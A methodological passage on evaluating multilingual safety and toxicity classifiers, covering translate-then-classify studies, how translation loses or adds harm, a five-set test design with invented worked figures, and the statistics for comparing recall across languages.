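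The measure is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Unlike AUPRC, it does not depend on the share of toxic items. The table shows the best AUC for each approach in 11 of the languages.

| Language | Original text, classifier trained on the same dataset | Original text, other classifier | Translated into English |
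|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |
| Arabic | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Thai | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Across all the languages, translating first beat the best classifier not trained on the same dataset in 13 of 16 cases. It beat classifiers trained on the same dataset in only 3 of 7. A developer with good labelled data in the language may therefore do as well or better without translation.

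Four of the 13 wins mean little because they are in languages where both approaches scored worse than guessing. There were six such languages (Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), with scores between 0.38 and 0.49. Five of the six come from a single dataset of Indian-language comments, so the scores may be low because its labels don't match what the classifiers treat as toxic.

The comparison is also biased towards translation, because the researchers picked the best combination for each language after seeing the results. For French, they compared the best of about 20 pairings of a translator and an English classifier with the one available classifier that had not been trained on the same dataset.

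A second comparison comes closer to the reverse test. The researchers used one multilingual classifier for both versions, though they still picked the best translator for each language. The classifier did better on the English version for 12 of 16 languages. Because its output was scored against human labels, this is better evidence of a language gap than the disagreements in the Urdu study. But the classifier is a small, older model for toxic comments, and the result may not hold for current safety classifiers or for requests for help with a crime.

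The benefit of translation grew with the quality of the translator and with the amount of web text in the language. Translation may therefore help least where classifiers are weakest. Amharic doesn't fit this pattern. It has the least web text of the 17 languages, yet translations by a small Llama model led to an almost perfect score. The paper does not explain why.

Translation also helped when the small Llama model was the classifier. In six of the seven languages with the least web text, the model was more accurate on English translations than on the originals. Extra training in translation improved the results in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of web text.

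### An earlier warning from Portuguese

*Should We Translate?* (Kobellarz and Silva, 2022), the best-known study of translation into English, collected 128,898 Portuguese comments on Brazil's 2018 presidential election from two news sites and translated them with Azure. After cleaning the data, Kobellarz and Silva scored about 96,000 comments in each language with Perspective. Scores were lower in English, and the most toxic comments dropped the most. One accurately translated complaint about corruption fell from 0.64 in Portuguese to 0.10 in English.

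Kobellarz and Silva conclude that translation artificially reduces toxicity. To check whether Perspective just scores Portuguese text as more toxic, they scored separate sets of very toxic and neutral comments written in each language, and found similar results. However, a difference between languages would be hard to detect with such extreme comments.

Other evidence suggests that Perspective did score Portuguese text too high. Roy and colleagues found many false alarms in Portuguese, and when Pozzobon and colleagues translated English sentences into Portuguese, most of the translations scored higher than the originals.

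Three volunteers also read samples of the original comments and chose which of the two scores fit better, without knowing which was which. They chose the Portuguese score 57.7% of the time on a random sample, but only 53.3% of the time on comments where the scores differed by an especially large amount. Agreement among the volunteers was low (kappa 0.18 and 0.33), so this is weak evidence that the English scores were wrong.

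*Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) gives this finding as the reason for scoring Portuguese posts in the original language.

### What slang, mixed language and taboo words lose

Even if Perspective was too harsh in Portuguese, some comments lost harmful meaning in translation. Several contained a pun that combines the politician Lula's name with "ladrão" (thief). The translator left the pun in Portuguese, so an English classifier would miss the insult. The translator also failed to translate words that users had disguised with dots and numbers.

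Translation into English can soften slang too. In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), 61 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors on Spanish tweets involved regional slang or idioms, which Google Translate had often softened.

Translation can also make harmless text look harmful. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic meme about a couple's quarrel. Its text, literally "You made me hate girls", is a harmless exaggeration in Arabic, but the English translation resembled hatred of women and the model flagged it. Translation had the opposite effect on sarcasm in Bengali memes, often turning it into a bland statement that the models passed.

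In tests on memes in six languages, seven models that read images and text together were worse at detection with translated captions throughout. Some of that loss may come from translating the captions but not the words inside the images, which meant a model often had to read two languages at once.

Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) warn in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that translating first adds errors when text is in dialect or mixes languages. Translating a mixed-language message into English also removes the mixing, which may be what confused the classifier. The low rate of changed labels on mixed Urdu and English posts does not contradict this, because part of each post was already in English and could change less.

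Taboo words need a separate check, because an average over ordinary posts can hide how translation affects them. *Toxic Bias* tested whether translators lower toxicity by leaving out swearwords. On samples of 10,000 tweets, the median difference between the original and English scores was 0.085 for German and about 0.01 for Italian. The German drop fits Perspective's known tendency to overrate German. But most of the Italian tweets had toxicity scores close to zero, so their median is weak evidence of how translation affected the few that contained strong abuse.

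### Running the check

1. Take a random sample of native text that local people have labelled, with both harmful and harmless items. Do not select items that the classifier missed in the original language, since its recall could then only improve in English.

2. Translate every item with two systems that are independent of the classifier. Count refusals and words left untranslated. In the Urdu study, GPT-4o refused to translate 23 posts, and the analysis left them out.

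3. As in the audit of a translated test set, have bilingual readers label the English versions before they see the originals, then mark any change in harm. Report results for all the items and for those that kept their harm label, and give slang, mixed-language text and taboo words their own rows.

4. Score the original and both translations with the same version of the classifier and the same threshold. Keep the scores as well as the verdicts.

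5. Count the disagreements in each direction, separately for harmful and harmless items. If the classifier flags E harmful items only in English and O only in the original, out of H harmful items in total, then

   recall in English − recall in the original = (E − O) / H.

The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(E + O − (E − O)²/H) / H. In the invented Urdu example, E is 25, O is 45 and H is 500, so recall is 4 points lower in English, with a margin of 3.3 points. The same calculation on harmless items gives the difference in false-positive rates.

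6. Compare the two translations with each other. If their verdicts differ as often as those for the original and the English, rewording alone could explain most of the individual changes. The average difference in recall can still be real if it has the same direction with both translators.

7. If recall is higher in English and the false-positive rate is no higher, the classifier is probably weaker in the original language, since translation is more likely to blur harm than to sharpen it. If recall is lower in English, read the translations before concluding that there is no language gap, because lost slang could produce the same result.

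## Separating the effects of language, translation and content

Testing a classifier on native text and its English translation shows how it handles local content in two languages. An ordinary translated test, which starts from English text, does the same for English content. A tester who runs both tests and has native speakers correct the translations from English can estimate how much of a performance gap comes from translation errors, how much from the language and how much from the content. No published safety test seems to include all these parts. Zhang and colleagues call for a multilingual safety dataset that is natively written, comparable across languages and less ambiguous, and note that no existing dataset fully meets these criteria.

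### The five sets

1. English originals.
2. Raw machine translations of the originals. These keep their original labels, even where the translation has lost the harm, because the aim is to reproduce the score that an ordinary translated test would give.
3. Corrected translations, which are the same items after an audit by native speakers.
4. Native text, labelled by local people.
5. The native text translated into English and checked by bilingual readers.

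The same version of the classifier scores all five sets at one threshold. The tester should choose that threshold beforehand on other English data, for example the one at which the classifier flags 5% of harmless prompts. Tuning the threshold separately for each set would hide part of the language gap. Results with separate thresholds are still worth reporting afterwards, since they show how much of the gap a developer could remove without retraining.

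The first three sets contain the same items in different forms, and so do the last two. Each item needs an identifier that stays with it, because spreadsheet mistakes can break the pairing. For *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, native speakers corrected machine translations in shared sheets. Some corrections ended up in the wrong cells, and some people changed the source text to match the translation. Locking the source column would prevent the second mistake.

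It also helps if correctors mark each edit as a change of meaning or a change of style. Otherwise the difference between raw and corrected translations will include any smoother wording they added.

The English originals and the native text contain different items, so comparing them is fair only if similar people produced them in similar ways. The safest approach is to commission both, with the same instructions on length, severity and kinds of harm. The mix of harms alone can change the result. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of fraud prompts and 75% of all others, in any language. If fraud makes up 20% of the English set and 40% of the native one, recall will be 79% in English and 83% on the native text. A tester can remove this effect by calculating recall for each kind of harm and giving each kind the same weight in both sets.

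Test sets also have to be filtered in the same way to be comparable. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* applied five open systems to hate-speech test cases that native-speaking experts had written or validated in 11 languages. It also reports that individual annotators' balanced accuracy on the same cases was 0.99 in English but 0.70 in French. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless items passed. The English figure was raised by filtering, because the English set had kept only cases on which most annotators agreed with the intended label.

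A tester can check for such differences by having a few native speakers label each set without seeing the existing labels. If their labels also match the existing ones less often on the native text, its items are probably harder or more disputed, which partly explains the classifier's lower score.

### An invented example

Suppose that each set has 300 harmful items and that the classifier has these recalls. All the figures are invented.

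| Set | Recall |
|---|---|
| English originals | 0.90 |
| Raw translations | 0.70 |
| Corrected translations | 0.78 |
| Native text | 0.65 |
| Native text translated into English | 0.80 |

Six differences are useful.

| Comparison | Difference | What it estimates | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English originals and raw translations | 0.20 | The gap that an ordinary translated test reports | Language, translation errors and translated style |
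| Corrected and raw translations | 0.08 | Translation errors | Changes of style by the correctors; errors they missed |
| English originals and corrected translations | 0.12 | Language, for English content | Translated style and remaining errors |
| English originals and native text | 0.25 | The gap that users meet | Language, style, content and difficulty |
| English originals and native text in English | 0.10 | Content | Difficulty, labelling standards and errors in the English translations |
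| Native text in English and native text | 0.15 | Language and style, for local content | Errors in the English translations |

The raw translated test shows a recall gap of 0.20. This overstates the effect of language on English content, which is 0.12, because translation errors add 0.08. It still understates the 0.25 gap that users encounter, because the test leaves out the local content and native wording that lower recall by another 0.13 (from 0.78 to 0.65).

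A developer could use these figures to decide what to fix. Better training data in the language might reduce the 0.15. The 0.10 is a weakness on local content even in English, so examples of local harms in any language might help.

How much of the drop is attributed to language and how much to content depends on which sets the tester compares. Changing from English to local content lowers the score by 0.10 in English and by 0.13 in the local language. The difference of 0.03 could mean that local content is especially hard to classify in the local language, but it could also come from native wording, which the corrected translations lack. The native rewrites used to test translated style would help to separate these two explanations.

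If translation into English softens the native text, the language effect again looks too small, but the total stays the same. If a perfect translation would have given a recall of 0.84 instead of 0.80, the true content effect is 0.06 and the true effect of language and style is 0.19, which still add up to 0.25.

Translation errors probably have a measurable effect on test results. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found that errors in machine-translated benchmarks were associated with lower accuracy, even after controlling for faults in the English and for whether the model had answered the English version correctly. They studied language models in general, not safety classifiers.

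### How much could be chance

The raw translations and the native text are different items, so their recalls vary independently. For two recalls p₁ and p₂ on sets of n₁ and n₂ items, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

The classifier's recall is 0.70 on raw translations and 0.65 on native text, with 300 items in each set. The difference of 0.05 is smaller than its margin of error of 0.075, so the data do not establish that the classifier does worse on native text. Nor do they establish that the translated test understates the gap users encounter, because subtracting the translated gap (0.20) from the native gap (0.25) makes the same comparison. The native gap is clear, with a margin of 0.064, and the content effect of 0.10 has a margin of 0.057.

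*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting how large a benchmark must be to detect the gap it shows. A tester would need about 1,400 harmful items in each set for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.70 and 0.65. With 300 items in each set, the true difference would have to be about 0.11 for the same chance of detection.

The effect of correcting the translations is easier to detect because the raw and corrected sets contain the same items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares this kind of pairing to giving two students the same exam, so that neither can score higher only because their exam was easier.

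Suppose the classifier catches 30 items only after correction and 6 only before it. The other 264 items have the same verdict both times. McNemar's test ignores those 264, because they don't show whether correction helps or hurts. If correction made no difference to recall, each changed item would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 576 / 36 = 16.

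A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce a value of 16 or more about once in 16,000 tests. The gain of 0.08 has a margin of error of 0.038. Wrongly treating the two sets as unrelated would have given a margin of 0.070.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The simple version above gave false alarms at most 5.4% of the time, against a target of 5%. The exact version and the version with a "continuity correction" were so conservative that they often missed real differences. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the "mid-p" version, which is easy to calculate and had a false alarm rate that never exceeded 5%. The choice matters most when few items change. In one of their medical examples, seven patients changed one way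 and one changed the other. The p-value was 0.034 with the simple version, 0.039 with mid-p and 0.070 with the exact version.

The 0.03 difference between the two content effects is too small to interpret, because its margin of error would be about 0.055 even if no item went against the trend in either paired comparison.

All these margins assume that the items are independent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals fail on small test sets and on sets whose questions come in groups. Native prompts often come in groups because one person writes many of them. If each group has m items and results within a group have correlation ρ, n items give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts by 30 writers (10 each) are worth about 158 independent prompts.

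When many languages are compared, the worst of them will look bad partly by chance. In simulations for *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%. The average gap between the best and the worst was 9.2 percentage points with 100 cases per language and 4.6 with 400. Resampling the data to put an interval around the gap did not reveal the problem, because the interval never included zero even though the true gap was zero. The paper recommends shuffling the results among the languages many times and checking how often the shuffled data produce a gap as large as the observed one.

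A tester with results for many classifiers and languages can also fit a single statistical model to all of them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, shows how such models can estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores and how difficult each item is.

### Why harmless items need the same provenance

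As the XSafety results showed, a classifier that flags too much scores well on a set with only harmful items, so each of the five sets needs harmless items as well. The harmless items also help explain a loss of recall. If the false-positive rate falls along with recall, a lower threshold may recover some of the missed harmful items, but if it rises, changing the threshold would only trade one kind of error for the other.

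The harmless items must have gone through the same steps as the harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that, for an early version, its developers translated only the harmful training prompts, so nearly all the training text in non-Latin scripts was harmful. The classifier learned to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged harmless sentences with almost complete confidence, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The developers fixed this by translating each harmful prompt together with a harmless counterpart on the same topic.

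A test set with the same imbalance would have given the faulty classifier a high score. If every harmful item is in Chinese and every harmless one is in English, a classifier that flags all Chinese text and nothing else gets a perfect score. If the harmless items are in Chinese too, its false-positive rate is 100%. Translated style can be a similar clue to whether an item is harmful, as in the toxicity prompts that Jain and colleagues collected.

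There is good evidence that classifiers learn such clues about where text came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train and test simple classifiers that detect malicious prompts from the internal signals of language models. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them was enough to determine the label. With one language model, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin held out a whole dataset at a time. A separate classifier correctly identified the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

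Balancing the labels within each dataset does not fully solve the problem. Fomin found that accuracy fell by 12.5 percentage points even on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. A tester should therefore also check whether the classifier's training data came from the same translator or the same English source as the test data.

Even in a balanced set, harmful and harmless items can be checked differently. The final version of the HaloGuard pipeline checked whether translations of harmful prompts had kept their intent, but skipped this check for harmless prompts on the grounds that a softened harmless request is still harmless. This is sensible for training data, but in a test set it would leave more mistranslations among the harmless items, including any that had become harmful in translation.

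Reporting only false positives is just as misleading as reporting only recall. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard flagged 26.2% of the harmless English cases and 19.9% of the harmless Hindi ones, which were in Latin script. Hindi had the lowest false-positive rate of the 11 languages, but the classifier missed 77.1% of the implicit hate in Hindi, compared with 8.6% in English. It separated hateful from harmless Hindi cases hardly better than chance, so a different threshold would not have helped. Qwen3Guard is meant to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech, which may explain some of its errors, but not why it did so much worse in Hindi than in English.

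### Precedents from tests of knowledge

Tests of language models' general knowledge raise the same problem. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a translated test can stand in for a native one. The translated test was MMLU, a large set of English multiple-choice exam questions, in DeepL machine translations into five Nordic and Baltic languages. The study compared it with six native benchmarks, one of which covers two of the languages, and ran 29 language models on each of the seven resulting pairings.

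Strong models do well on most tests, so similar rankings alone would not show that the translated test measures the same thing as the native one. Thellmann and colleagues therefore fitted two equations for each pairing:

native score = a + b × log(model size) + c × reading score

native score = a + b × log(model size) + c × reading score + d × translated score

The reading score comes from a comprehension test in the same language, so it serves as a proxy for language ability. If the second equation predicts native scores better than the first, the translated test adds information beyond a model's size and its command of the language. The gain in R² is the extra share of the variation between models that the second equation explains. Kendall's τ measures how similar the two rankings are, and it equals 1 when they are identical.

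| Native test | Content | Kendall's τ | Gain in R² | Evidence that translation adds information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 0.128 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Exam questions | 0.87 | 0.076 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Culture, geography and current affairs | 0.85 | 0.041 | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 0.88 | 0.024 | Robust |
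| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Exam questions | 0.72 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | Citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 0.009 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 0.035 | None |

A result counted as robust only if it was significant, its interval excluded zero, and it stayed significant no matter which of the 17 model families the researchers left out. The gain for Exam-ET looks small because size and reading ability already explained 95.4% of the variation, but the translated test explained about half of the rest.

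The translated test worked best where the native one covered similar school and university subjects. It added no significant information about knowledge of Sweden, which SwedishFacts measures. With a τ of 0.51, about a quarter of all pairs of models would rank in the opposite order on the two tests. The format may be partly responsible, because SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven in which models write their own answers. A translated test can still be useful when much of the native test's content is local, since the result for the Norwegian quiz was robust.

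The study then controlled for general knowledge by adding each model's score on the English MMLU. Six of the seven translated tests still added significant information, with SwedishFacts again the exception. The study thus statistically separates language ability and general knowledge from other factors, and infers the role of local content from where the translated test fails. It cannot show whether translated scores are too high or too low, because a translated test that overrated every model by ten points would still rank them correctly and pass.

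The same method would suit safety classifiers if a tester had results for a few dozen of them. The tester could use English recall in place of model size and check whether recall on translated text helps to predict recall on natively written text.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) comes closer to the five-set design. Native speakers wrote 500 questions of local interest in each of 31 languages, including English. Human translators and machine translation systems each translated the English questions into the other languages, and the other questions into English. The main results cover 11 language models and use half of the questions in each language.

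All 11 models scored lower on average with machine translations from English than with human translations, by up to 5.8 points. But in Russian, Swedish and Urdu, scores were higher with the machine translations, so correcting machine translations may not always raise recall.

Local questions were about as hard as translated English ones on average, but the gap varied widely between languages. GPT-4o scored up to 22 points lower on local questions than on translated ones in some languages, and up to 14 points higher in others. With 250 questions per set, chance could produce a difference of about 9 points in the most extreme of 30 languages, so the largest differences are probably real, but many of the smaller ones may not be. The models ranked in the same order on both kinds of question.

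The three best models also scored 3 to 6 points higher on average when local questions were in the local language than in English translation. If classifiers behave the same way, recall could be higher on native text than on its English translation, and the "language" effect would be negative. A classifier may have learned a local insult or the name of a local group only from text in that language.

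### A cheaper design

Correcting translations and collecting native text cost far more than the rest of the design. A tester with a small budget can keep 300 harmful English originals and their raw translations, have people correct a random 100 of the translations, and collect 150 harmful native items. The harmless half of each set can be the same size. The tester then has 250 harmful items to correct or collect instead of 600.

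At the rates in the invented example, the classifier would catch 10 of the 100 items only after correction and 2 only before it. The difference is still significant, with a mid-p value of 0.02, but the effect of 0.08 now has a margin of 0.066. The native gap of 0.25 would have a margin of 0.084. The 100 items must again be a random sample, not a selection of the classifier's misses.

If the gap on native text is large enough to need explaining, the tester can then translate that text into English. With 150 native items, a content effect of 0.10 would have a margin of error of about 0.07, so only large content effects would be clear. If there is money for only one new set, it should be native text, because none of the translated sets can show the gap that users encounter.

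### Checking a published gap

1. Find the provenance of the text in every language separately. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint test of chatbots by government AI institutes, a mix of people and software translated the English sets into nine languages, and some languages had only part of the data. An average over such languages compares different things.

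2. Look for the name and version of the translator, and for a count of refusals and missing items. If the test uses only one translator, its particular errors may account for some of the gap.

3. Check who audited the translations, how many they read and whether they chose the items at random. A language model's approval is weak evidence in languages it handles badly. In a trial for *HaloGuard 1.0*, an automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that other checks, including manual review, had found accurate.

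4. See whether native speakers labelled the final text or the developers copied the English labels. Look for agreement figures too. In the French hate-speech cases described above, annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless items hateful, so a classifier that flagged them was not clearly wrong.

5. Make sure that there are harmless items in each language and that they have the same provenance as the harmful ones.

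6. Compare the share of harmful items in each language. If the shares differ, rely on recall and false-positive rates, not on F1 or AUPRC.

7. Look for the number of items and an interval for each language, and for a paired test where the items are translations of each other. With 100 harmful items and a recall of 0.70, the margin of error is about 0.09 before any comparison with English.
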